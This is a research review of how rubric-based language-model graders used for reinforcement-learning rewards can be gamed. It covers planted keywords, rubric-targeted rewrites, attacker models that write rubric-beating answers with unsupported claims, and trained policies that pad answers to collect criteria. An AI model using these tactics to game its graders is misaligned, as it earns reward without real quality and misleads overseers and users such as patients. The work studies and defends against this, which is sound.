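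Some grading templates mention keywords explicitly. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* instructs its grader to go by "meaning and evidence, not keyword presence". This should stop a grader from accepting a response just because it contains the right words. It is less useful against a sentence like "Diet is an important consideration with warfarin", which is meaningful and on topic but only mentions diet.

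*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which grades students' written answers, has one of the strictest prompts. Written in German, it forbids the grader to add implicit statements, excludes rhetorical questions and ideas the student rejects, and counts doubtful cases as unmet. These rules guard against crediting inferred content, but the prompt also uses "mentioned/fulfilled" as one term for content that is clearly recognizable in the answer. A grader following it would check carefully that the content is there, but might never check whether the student explained it.

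Fan and Yoon's grader separates the two questions by giving each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. The grader's prompt also includes the line "Topical overlap, confidence, and an intention to act do not establish fulfillment", which covers the answer to the stent patient almost exactly. When Fan and Yoon used only the satisfaction score and also removed a cap on responses with unsupported claims, the trained policy scored 1.22 points lower on a difficult part of HealthBench and 2.59 lower on a benchmark of dental X-rays. These differences are modest, come from single training runs, and don't isolate the effect on mentions that fail to fulfill a criterion.

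A stricter prompt can also make a grader less accurate. Peng and colleagues tested a prompt that requires criteria to be explicitly and completely satisfied, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on met and unmet criteria. For coding transcripts, the prompt raised balanced accuracy by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6, a stronger grader on that task. For research reports, it lowered balanced accuracy for four of the six graders. A model that already applies criteria carefully may reject good answers when given such a prompt. A developer would have to test each prompt with the particular grader before trusting it.

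### Criteria that do the grader's thinking

Another approach is to give the grader less to decide. Zhang and colleagues distinguish criteria that contain the knowledge needed for grading from criteria that rely on the grader to supply it. "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" includes the correct explanation, but a grader applying "Provides a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when freezing" has to know what an accurate explanation would be.

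Four graders agreed with a reference grader more often on criteria that contain the answer than on criteria that require the grader to know it. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.72 for the first group and 0.61 for the second. The comparison is rough because only 59 of the 5,386 criteria were in the second group, but the difference was in the same direction for all four graders.

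This makes topical alignment less likely, because the grader knows exactly which claim to look for, but it may make criterion-stuffing worse. Zhang and colleagues write that a grader facing the hydrogen-bonding criterion "only verifies presence", so one clause about hydrogen bonds is enough. Graders become more consistent partly because the test is easier to apply, and a policy that learns to insert the right clause will pass it without a grading error. Zhang and colleagues do list resistance to hacking among their design principles, and their rewritten prompts produced a larger share of criteria about reasoning (24.6 percent, against 5.9 percent for the original prompts), which a lone clause is less likely to satisfy.

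### Weaker and stronger graders

Before choosing their training graders, Mahmoud and colleagues had seven candidates grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared each verdict with the reference panel's majority vote. A false positive is a criterion that the candidate marks met and the panel marks unmet, and a false negative is the reverse.

| Grader | Medicine: false positives | Medicine: false negatives | Science: false positives | Science: false negatives |
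|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The paper uses GPT-4o-mini as the weak training grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. The strong grader costs substantially more to run, which the paper gives as one reason developers often use weak ones.

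All seven graders make more false positives than false negatives in both fields, so their errors push the reward upward instead of cancelling out and only adding noise.

The percentages are shares of all verdicts, so they understate how often an award is wrong. An untrained policy's answers fail most criteria, so correct awards are also few. If the panel marked 30 percent of the criteria met, which is close to the scores it gave such answers, GPT-4o-mini would be wrong in about 31 percent of its awards in medicine and 44 percent in science. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures would be about 15 and 17 percent.

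These rates also come from models that had not yet been trained on a grader's scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used physician-written medical criteria to compare two graders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a model from the same family as the grader used in training. On about a quarter of the criteria, the second grader passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, and this share rose to nearly half after training.

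### How far the panel agrees with human experts

All of these error rates rely on the panel's verdict being correct. To test that assumption, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. They report macro-F1, the average of one score for the criteria experts passed and one for those they failed. Each score falls when the grader leaves out criteria that belong in that group or includes ones that don't. A macro-F1 of 100 would mean perfect agreement.

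Measured against the experts' labels, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, and the three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. These results confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker grader, though by a smaller margin than its disagreement with the panel suggests.

The comparison with expert labels doesn't show that the panel is better than GPT-OSS-120B, which did about as well as the panel's own members. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion gave 80.5 and 80.3, no better than a single member. The authors regard their counts of incorrect credit as conservative because the panel has to be unanimous. That is reasonable for GPT-4o-mini, but a human expert might also have given some of the credits that GPT-OSS-120B gave and the panel rejected. The expert labels also cover different prompts and rubrics, and answers by GPT-4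 and GPT-4 Turbo, so they test the panel's general competence and not its verdicts on the trained policy's answers.

### Predicting the verdict without the response

A grader could also go wrong by relying on the criterion more than on the response. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by having a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, grade answers by four language models against about 43,000 HealthBench criteria. They then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy on held-out criteria ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

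This doesn't prove that the grader ignored the responses. Most answers to a medical question advise seeing a doctor, and few state a particular dose, so a classifier could learn that difference even from a perfect grader's verdicts.

Bagaria and colleagues recognized the problem and ran two further tests. In one, they kept the response the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed in only 16.8 percent of cases for one answering model and 32.2 percent for another. In most of the remaining cases, the grader marked both versions of the criterion unmet, which is often correct, since a response that never discusses a drug neither recommends it nor advises against it. The grader marked both versions met in only 0.8 and 3.1 percent of cases, so this test gives little sign of undeserved credit.

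The other test kept the criterion fixed and varied the response. Another model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it, and the researchers inspected the pairs. The grader passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. In total, it passed 59 percent of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40 percent of those meant to violate it. Some of these errors may come from Mistral-7B's answers rather than the grader, because in 17.8 percent of the pairs the grader passed only the answer meant to violate the criterion. The grader is also much smaller than those that usually supply rewards, so the 40 percent can't be used as the error rate for GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B.

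## Tests that plant keywords in answers that should fail

To isolate the effect of keywords on grading, researchers take a text that should fail, add keywords to it and grade it again. A count of grading errors can't show what caused them. When a grader wrongly gives credit for "Diet is an important consideration with warfarin", the word "diet" may have misled it, but so may the confident tone or the length of the surrounding answer.

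None of these tests trained a policy. The added text came from researchers or from a model instructed to write it, so the tests show what a grader will reward but not whether a policy would learn to produce it. If the added text contained real information rather than filler, a grader that rewarded it may have been grading correctly.

### Search queries planted in irrelevant text

The clearest early test comes from research on search engines, where language models increasingly label which passages answer which queries. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, the newest being GPT-4o from May 2024. Each model labeled passages on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing the exact answer).

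GPT-4 with the simplest prompt labeled 53 percent of about 4,200 real passages as relevant, while human assessors labeled 33 percent as relevant. The passages GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80 percent of the query's words on average, compared with 69 percent for those it correctly rejected. This is only a correlation, so the researchers then planted query words themselves.

Some of the test passages were 100 random English words in a row, and the others were real passages that both the human assessors and the model under test had labeled 0. The query was inserted into both kinds, either whole or as separate words scattered through the text. In all four conditions, the planted text added no information that could answer the query, because it was only the query's own words.

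With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 labeled about 26 percent of the random-word passages as perfectly relevant. Inserting the whole query caused more errors than scattering query words through the passage. Two longer prompts reduced these errors. One required an explanation with the label, and the other told the model to judge how useful the passage would be for a report. GPT-4o made the fewest errors, especially on random-word passages, but most of the nine models made some.

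Real passages caused larger errors across the models than random words did. Most of GPT-4's wrong labels were 1, though, which the scale defines as a passage that "seems related to the query but does not answer it". That arguably describes a passage with the query pasted into it, so only the labels of 2 and 3 are clear mistakes.

In another test, Alaofi and colleagues planted a sentence claiming that the passage was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. This was less effective at raising scores than planting the query itself. Nearly all the larger models still gave every random-word passage a 0. The query's words could evidently raise these models' scores even when an explicit claim of relevance did not.

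Ordinary accuracy checks can miss this weakness. GPT-4 agreed with the human assessors about as well as people agree with one another, with every prompt. Across all combinations of model and prompt, those that agreed more with people tended to make smaller errors on planted text (a correlation of −0.68), but the simplest prompt produced much larger errors despite good agreement.

Keyword stuffing is also a concern for researchers who grade essays by machine. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) warns that piling on synonyms or needless technical terms can mislead statistical measures of how varied or advanced a writer's vocabulary is, though the warning isn't based on a test that planted such words. A language model should be harder to fool because it can read the sentences around a term, so GPT-4's acceptance of random words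 is more surprising.

### Newer models and a better control

In March 2025, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* described the evidence on keyword stuffing as initial and its extent across models and tasks as largely unknown. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues have since repeated part of the test with two newer models in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026). They inserted the whole query into passages from one of the same collections and counted how often a model rated a passage above the human label.

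This false-positive rate rose from 22 to 27 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26 to 38 percent for Qwen3-32B. (The paper's text gives starting rates of 19 and 23 percent instead, which would make the increases 8 and 15 points.) The planted text again lacked substance. Mahmoud and colleagues considered GPT-OSS-20B as one of seven candidate training graders, so the weakness affects at least one model that people might plausibly use for rewards today.

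Translating the query didn't remove the effect. A Vietnamese version raised GPT-OSS-20B's rate to 31 percent, more than the English one did. The passages were in English, so matching letters in the query and passage can't fully explain the effect. The model seems to have detected the query's meaning and counted that toward relevance.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grader can distinguish informative text from text that only repeats a query's words. They added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and the model had rejected. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence uses "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of words that appear together. A second repeats the query. A third answers it without using either word, by stating that these orange fish keep getting bigger throughout their lives. A grader that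 judges meaning should raise the passage's label only for the third.

The paper concludes that relevance labels can be highly sensitive to surface wording. Its four models have three to eight billion parameters, fewer than most graders that supply rewards. Yu and colleagues also found that expanding a passage without changing its meaning tended to raise its label if the label was initially low. If planting keywords makes an answer noticeably longer, some of the gain may therefore come from length. This is less of a problem when a short query is added to a 100-word passage.

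A developer also could not find the undeserved labels by looking for low probabilities, because on ordinary passages the models assigned almost the same probability to their wrong "relevant" labels as to their correct ones. For Qwen-3-8B on one collection, the average was 0.976 for wrong labels and 0.977 for correct ones.

### Answers rewritten to appeal to a rubric

A relevance label answers one broad question, whereas a rubric gives the grader a list of specific ones. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an answer can be altered to appeal to such a list. They took 1,056 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the weaker one to suit a rubric. The rewrite was supposed to preserve the meaning, so the added text should have been mostly superficial. GPT-4o-mini may still have added some information, so this is a less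 pure test than planting a query.

Six graders then scored both answers. A grader was correct if it scored the better answer more than half a point higher. The table shows each grader's accuracy when it had the rubric, and how much the rewriting changed its accuracy with and without the rubric.

| Grader | Accuracy with rubric, original answers | Accuracy with rubric, rewritten answers | Change with rubric | Change without rubric |
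|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.9% | 64.4% | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.8% | 66.3% | −3.5 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.8% | 63.5% | −7.3 | −3.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 70.3% | 66.5% | −3.8 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.7% | 69.3% | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| o4-mini | 74.2% | 71.1% | −3.0 | −2.3 |

Every grader with a rubric became less accurate, but most also became less accurate without one (last column). For Qwen2.5-32B and o4-mini, nearly all of the loss also occurred without the rubric, which suggests that the rewritten answers looked better regardless of it. Some may really have been better, in which case a higher score was correct and the original ranking no longer applied. The difference between the last two columns is the loss that depends on the rubric. It ranges from 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-32B to 3.8 for QwQ-32B, or about 4 to 40 of the 1,056 pairs.

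GPT-4o-mini, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their weak training grader, lost the most accuracy. It had also written the altered answers, so a preference for its own style could explain part of the drop.

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which write out a long analysis before answering, are more vulnerable than ordinary ones. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 fit this pattern when compared with Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3. But o4-mini is also a reasoning model, and having the rubric hurt its performance much less than GPT-4o-mini's.

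A second test in the paper comes closer to hollow text. The researchers rewrote flawed solutions to olympiad mathematics problems in the style of the official solution, while trying to keep the quality of the content constant. The attack succeeded when a grader that had found the error in the original solution missed it in the rewritten one. The success rate was 55 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 32 percent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with a baseline of 8 percent for each on unaltered solutions. The researchers suspect that graders treat formulaic expressions such as "therefore" and "let x be" as signs of quality. The graders had a reference solution but no rubric, so the test shows the effect of sounding like a good answer rather than of naming what a criterion requires.

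### Answers written to beat the rubric

In the tests above, the grader makes the mistake. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) instead tests whether the rubric itself rewards the wrong content when a language model writes it. Its tasks call for a confident conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to explain why the request can't be met.

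One task requires a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence contains no prevention trials and gives no such probability. A Claude Sonnet model still wrote a rubric that gave 20 of its 100 points for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials had been done. An answer asserting 0.0 percent scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no probability scored 36.

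The researchers had eleven models write rubrics for 150 such tasks. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer intended to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded this answer alongside the honest one. A rubric counted as exploited if the attacking answer scored at least as high as the honest one and broke a set of rules about what the evidence allowed. This happened with 8 percent of the rubrics from Claude Opus 5 and 26 percent of those from GPT-5.4-mini, with the other nine models in between.

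The attacking answers made definite claims that the evidence didn't support, which is closer to inventing facts than to mention without fulfillment. The grader often applied the rubric correctly. Replacing Haiku with two other Claude models in 60 cases never changed whether a rubric counted as exploited, although only 10 of those answers had broken the rules.

Exploitation rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer broke the rules. For one set of 45 difficult tasks, Qin and colleagues kept the rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only that model. The rate was 33 percent with Claude Opus 5, 67 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Rubrics written directly from the rules were never exploited on these tasks. This shows that a rubric can do much better, but the comparison favors the rubrics written from the rules because the same rules also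 defined what counted as a violation.

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar attack on criteria that apply to many prompts. A model wrote answers meant to score well on one criterion while violating its intent, and a separate model checked the answers that scored at least 7 out of 10. The attacks succeeded 46.4 percent of the time with the original criteria and 36.0 percent after another model revised them, for example by adding clauses about what not to reward or a cap on the score. Agreement between graders barely changed.

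This is some of the most direct evidence that rewording a criterion makes it harder to exploit. But the attacks could use any trick, including false claims, so the improvement isn't specific to keywords. The revised sets also had 18 criteria instead of 20, which may account for part of the improvement. Human reviewers agreed with 72.7 percent of the checking model's exploit flags in the sample they reviewed.

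Both papers found that a specific rubric can be easier to attack than a vague one. On the 45 difficult tasks, seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that were exploited at least as often as a generic rubric asking for a decisive, well-cited answer. An attacker can read a specific criterion and claim exactly what it requires, but a policy that can't read the rubric doesn't start with this advantage.

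Qin and colleagues also ran a small test under conditions closer to the start of training. A model that never saw the rubric wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 difficult tasks. In 13 tasks, at least one answer was honest, and the rubric never ranked a dishonest answer first in those tasks. In the other five, every answer broke the rules, so there was no honest one to choose. A rubric that an informed attacker can beat may therefore still rank ordinary answers well, but five samples per task can't show what a policy would find after hundreds of updates.

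### Asking about the whole answer

Planted terms can also lower a grade. In the naming test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming an item raised the medical reward. Most criteria in those rubrics concern a particular item, so an addition can satisfy one and will seldom violate another. The paper also introduces a criterion that requires the whole answer to address what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The training grader applied this criterion to an untrained model's answers before and after several edits.

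| Edit to the answer | Marked unmet |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Paraphrase with the same content | 56.3% |
| Key sentence deleted | 57.1% |
| Mildly inappropriate recommendation inserted | 80.5% |
| Rubric terms added | 81.7% |

The paper describes the planted text only as rubric terms, so it probably had little substance. Whether a grader rewards or penalizes such terms evidently depends on the question it is asked. An extra sentence can only help if the question is whether the response describes whiplash as a common injury, but the same sentence can count against the response if the question is whether it stays in scope.

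The grader answered the broader question poorly. Removing the key sentence hardly changed its verdicts, and it failed more than half of the untouched answers. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reviewed a sample of the unmet verdicts and judged that 52.0 percent of those on untouched answers were unwarranted, as were 67.3 percent of those on variants that only added detail.

If those variants are the answers with added rubric terms, the reviewer upheld unmet verdicts on about 26 percent of the untouched answers and 27 percent of the edited ones. Almost all of the increase in unmet verdicts, from 54.0 to 81.7 percent, would then be unwarranted. The paper concludes that the criterion responds to length rather than errors. The reviewer could also be wrong, since a string of unexplained terms arguably does make an answer less focused.

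Even so, adding the criterion to the medical checklists cut the reward for naming an item from 7.3 to 3.0 points. Naming an item still raised the score, although the criterion carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, which is a lot for a single criterion.

A grader asked about only one item has no reason to mark down padding, but when asked about the whole answer, it has a reason to mark down almost any long response. A question between these two might work better, such as whether the response explains why this patient needs each test it names. A bare list of tests would then fail, while a long answer that justified each test would pass.

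## Why adding up criteria pays for naming them

The whole-answer criterion left some reward for naming an item, partly because of the formula that turns verdicts into a reward. Under additive aggregation, each criterion the grader marks as met adds its full weight, regardless of how the response did on the others. So even with an accurate grader, a policy can earn points for easy criteria while failing the one that matters most to the user.

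### A fixed price for each criterion

Let $p_j$ be the probability that the grader marks criterion $j$ met. If all weights are positive, the expected reward and its derivative are

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_j}=\frac{w_j}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The derivative measures how much the expected reward rises as the policy becomes more likely to satisfy a criterion. It depends only on the weights, so it is the same for a hard criterion and an easy one of equal weight, regardless of which other criteria the response satisfies.

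When criteria are added up, a response that misses a critical one can make up the lost points with easier ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation. In the paper's example, the critical criterion is a correct triage decision (how urgently a patient needs care) and the easy one is a reminder to stay hydrated. Suppose the two have equal weight, and the same amount of training could raise the chance of the reminder from 30 to 90 percent but the chance of a correct triage decision only from 30 to 35 percent. Learning the reminder would then add twelve times as much reward as improving triage.

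The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of what the optimizer will do. Under a weighted sum, a response that both names the criteria and makes a decision scores higher than one that does only one of these, but leaving out the decision lowers the score only slightly.

A verdict of "met" always adds the criterion's full weight to the score, but the extra reward for actually meeting the criterion depends on the grader. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as its average score when responses satisfy it minus its average score when they don't. Meeting the criterion raises the average reward by the weight multiplied by this gain. For example, if a grader passes 95 percent of responses that explain a drug interaction and 60 percent of those that only mention it, a mention gets 60 percent of the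 weight on average and the explanation adds only another 35 percent. A lenient grader makes compensation worse because it lowers the extra reward for meeting a criterion. When Fan and colleagues measured the gain for yes/no verdicts by the model Mistral-7B, it averaged 0.71 and varied widely between criteria.

### Paying only for complete groups

The alternative in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is conjunctive grouping. A language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups, which the paper calls dimensions, and a group counts only if all of its criteria hold. For group $G_k$, with verdicts $c_j$ equal to 1 or 0,

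$$s_k=\prod_{j\in G_k}c_j,\qquad W_k=\sum_{j\in G_k}w_j,\qquad r=\frac{\sum_k W_k\,s_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

A single unmet criterion makes the product zero, and the response loses the weight of the whole group. (For a penalty criterion, $c_j$ is 1 when the response avoids the fault, and the weight counts as positive.) If the policy satisfies the criteria independently of one another, the price of criterion $j$ in group $k$ becomes

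$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_j}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{i\in G_k,\,i\neq j}p_i$$

Under grouping, the expected gain from meeting a criterion depends on the probability that the response meets all the others in its group. Suppose a group worth 59 of 233 points has eight criteria of equal weight. Under the weighted sum, meeting any one of them adds about 0.032 to the reward. Under grouping, if the policy meets each of the other seven 30 percent of the time, the expected gain is 0.25 × 0.3⁷, or about 0.00006. An isolated fragment adds almost nothing because the response will nearly always fail another criterion in the group. If the policy meets each of the other seven 90 percent of the time, the expected gain is 0.12, almost four times the gain under the weighted sum, so the reward is concentrated on the last missing pieces of a nearly complete group.

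Treating the criteria as independent is a simplification. An answer that meets one criterion in a group is probably better overall and more likely to meet the rest, so the real value of a fragment is higher than 0.00006. That value still falls as the answer becomes less likely to meet the other criteria.

The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. The clause names something that voids the group whatever else the response contains, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric includes it because conjunction only affects what the criteria already cover. If no criterion forbids a needless test, recommending one doesn't lower the score under either formula.

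In these experiments, the training grader reads the description of a group and returns one verdict for all of it, rather than a program multiplying separate verdicts. This makes grading harder in one respect, because the most common grading errors Mahmoud and colleagues found involved responses that met only part of a criterion. Grouping turns every item into a criterion with many parts, so a grader that overlooks a missing part could mistakenly award 59 points instead of seven or eight.

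### The car-accident rubric under both formulas

The car-accident rubric, which has 32 criteria and 233 points, shows the difference. It has criteria about whiplash (7 points) and the accident (8), but also criteria for avoiding a single certain diagnosis (9) and listing concrete urgent warning signs (10).

Here is an invented hollow answer: "Neck and abdominal pain after a car accident can have several causes, and nobody can be certain from a description. Whiplash is common after a collision. Warning signs include dizziness, vomiting and numbness." It never tells the patient to see a doctor, but it satisfies all four criteria as worded, so even a careful grader would award the points. If it meets none of the other 28 criteria, it scores 34/233, or 0.15, under the weighted sum.

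ProRubric sorts the 32 criteria into four groups, and the hollow answer fails each of them.

| Group | Weight | Why the hollow answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognition | 59 | Doesn't send the patient for urgent examination |
| Possible causes | 118 | Gives only minor explanations, though internal injury is possible |
| Expected workup | 36 | Describes no examination, laboratory test or scan |
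| Accessible communication | 20 | Doesn't end by repeating the key safety message |
| **Reward** | 233 | 0/233 = 0.00 |

Compensation is easier to see in a longer answer. Suppose one criterion worth 10 points requires the response to recommend urgent care. A policy that drops the recommendation but adds the accident statement and the whiplash sentence loses 10 points and gains 15, so the worse answer gets a higher weighted sum. With grouping, the two additions add no points unless they complete a group, and dropping the recommendation from a complete emergency group loses 59 points.

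Even with grouping, however, points from one group can compensate for points lost in another. An answer that misses only the urgent-care criterion scores 223/233, or 0.96, under the weighted sum. Under grouping it scores 174/233, or 0.75, because the points from the other three groups are still added together. The penalty is larger, but 0.75 is still a high reward for an answer that could leave someone at home with internal bleeding.

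Grouping can also be too harsh. An answer that meets 28 of the 32 criteria but misses one in each group scores zero, the same as the hollow answer. If all the responses sampled for a prompt score zero, GRPO has no differences to learn from. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, about two thirds of the sampled sets of responses received identical rewards.

### What grouping does to a planted name

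The editing test on medical answers from an untrained model shows what each formula rewards. The paper compared the weighted sum with the full ProRubric method and with "verbatim groups", which keep the original criteria word for word and only tell the grader that all of them must hold.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Verbatim groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
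| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the content | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping alone removed the detectable reward for naming an item (the 95 percent interval runs from −1.9 to +1.4). The criteria were worded the same, so better wording can't explain this. The result also suggests that the grader didn't often pass a whole group because of one added name, at least on answers from an untrained model.

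The third row is less encouraging. Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice lowered the score by less than one point, so an answer that loses its most important recommendation and gains a name scores about six points higher. Verbatim grouping removed the gain from the name but didn't increase the penalty for the deletion, probably because most groups were already failing in these answers and had no credit to lose.

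### Training with the same criteria and a different formula

To test whether the formula also changes what a policy learns, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on RubricHub's medical prompts with different versions of the reward, using three runs of 300 steps for each version. They then scored the policies on two measures from HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the benchmark's prompt-specific criteria, the kind of score papers usually report. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria concern whether the response makes the right decision for the user, for example by clearly stating an emergency referral.

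| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Verbatim groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
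| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, changed weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Training with the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. One prompt in the appropriateness test reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which is that the referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. The ProRubric policy replied with 5,277 characters and met both. This example was hand-picked, but the averages show the same pattern.

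Verbatim grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, or about a third. Its results varied between runs, but its worst run (31.9) beat the best run with the weighted sum (28.4). The pattern was similar on the larger Qwen3-8B model, where the weighted sum scored 29.5 and ProRubric scored 45.8.

Halving the length limit made responses 42 percent shorter but raised appropriateness by only about one point. The ProRubric policy gave longer answers than the policy with the halved limit and still scored almost ten points higher, so length can't explain the whole drop in appropriateness. It may still explain part of it, since the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

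Changing the weights failed too. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weight of duplicates and formatting items to zero, and added a small penalty for needless tests. In a checklist of 32 equal items, this would raise a critical criterion from about 3 percent of the reward to about 9. A response that misses the criterion loses only that fixed amount, and it can make up the loss by mentioning a few others.

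The training data doesn't seem to be the cause either. A model trained to imitate example responses from RubricHub, without reinforcement learning, scored 66.3 on appropriateness. Under the weighted sum, a penalty for drifting from the untrained model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage then rose by less than two points, so the policy had learned little.

The results don't show that a strict "all or nothing" rule is necessary. The holistic score, Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation, has no groups and did as well as ProRubric. Giving partial credit for each group also did about as well as giving none, so the paper doesn't claim that conjunction is the better operator. None of the successful versions gives a criterion its own separate reward.

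It is also hard to say how much of the damage came from naming. The weighted sum rewarded a planted name the most and produced the least appropriate policy. ProRubric with the extra whole-answer criterion penalized a planted name by 3.9 points and produced the most appropriate trained policy in this comparison, at 43.1. But these two rewards are also at opposite extremes for needless tests, at +0.3 and −9.4 respectively, so either difference, or both, could explain the outcome.

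A model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures rather than physicians. On criteria that physicians had labeled, its agreement score was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, so it is a reasonable but imperfect substitute. It had also written ProRubric's group descriptions, but appropriateness changed by less than two points when another model wrote them. The holistic score needed no rewriting.

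### What grouping leaves in place

Even the full method leaves appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model. The paper describes this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that fail most of the prompt-specific requirements. Judges that saw no rubric disagreed about which model's answers were better. In pairs where a judge had a stable preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over ProRubric 33 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 80 percent.

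Much of the remaining gap probably comes from added substantive material that nobody requested. Grouping doesn't remove the reward for this material and may even increase it. When the researchers lengthened 35 medical answers, the weighted sum rose by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward by 48.8. The sample is small and the additions were large, but the result makes sense because substantive text can complete a group, which a bare name rarely does. Training can therefore still favor long answers after a policy has stopped listing terms.

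The same problem appears in science, although planted names earned nothing there. Training with the weighted sum lowered a score for focused and suitable answers by 11.2 points. Verbatim grouping and the holistic score each recovered at most 3.2 of those points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The paper suggests that science criteria already describe substantial derivations, so joining many of them overloads the grader unless they are also rewritten. In writing, the same kind of score rose by 16 points under the weighted sum, an exception the paper can't explain.

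ProRubric scored lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions whose rubrics reward wide coverage. The scores were 61.1 and 62.9 with the smaller model, and 64.9 and 65.8 with the larger one. ProRubric's answers tended to summarize the main methods and leave out niche ones. For a user who wants a complete list, each correct item is useful by itself, and a weighted sum reflects that fairly well.

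### Missing criteria or the wrong formula

Mahmoud and colleagues instead argue that quality declines because the policy pads its answers, and that it does so because the rubrics contain so little about what to avoid. In their medical run with the stronger training grader, the reference panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when it didn't. The trained answers were more complete but less concise, less relevant and less factually correct.

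Missing criteria are enough for this explanation to hold, even if the formula is sound. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that later work reweight the rubric or add criteria that penalize specific faults. Researchers have since tried such changes in two papers.

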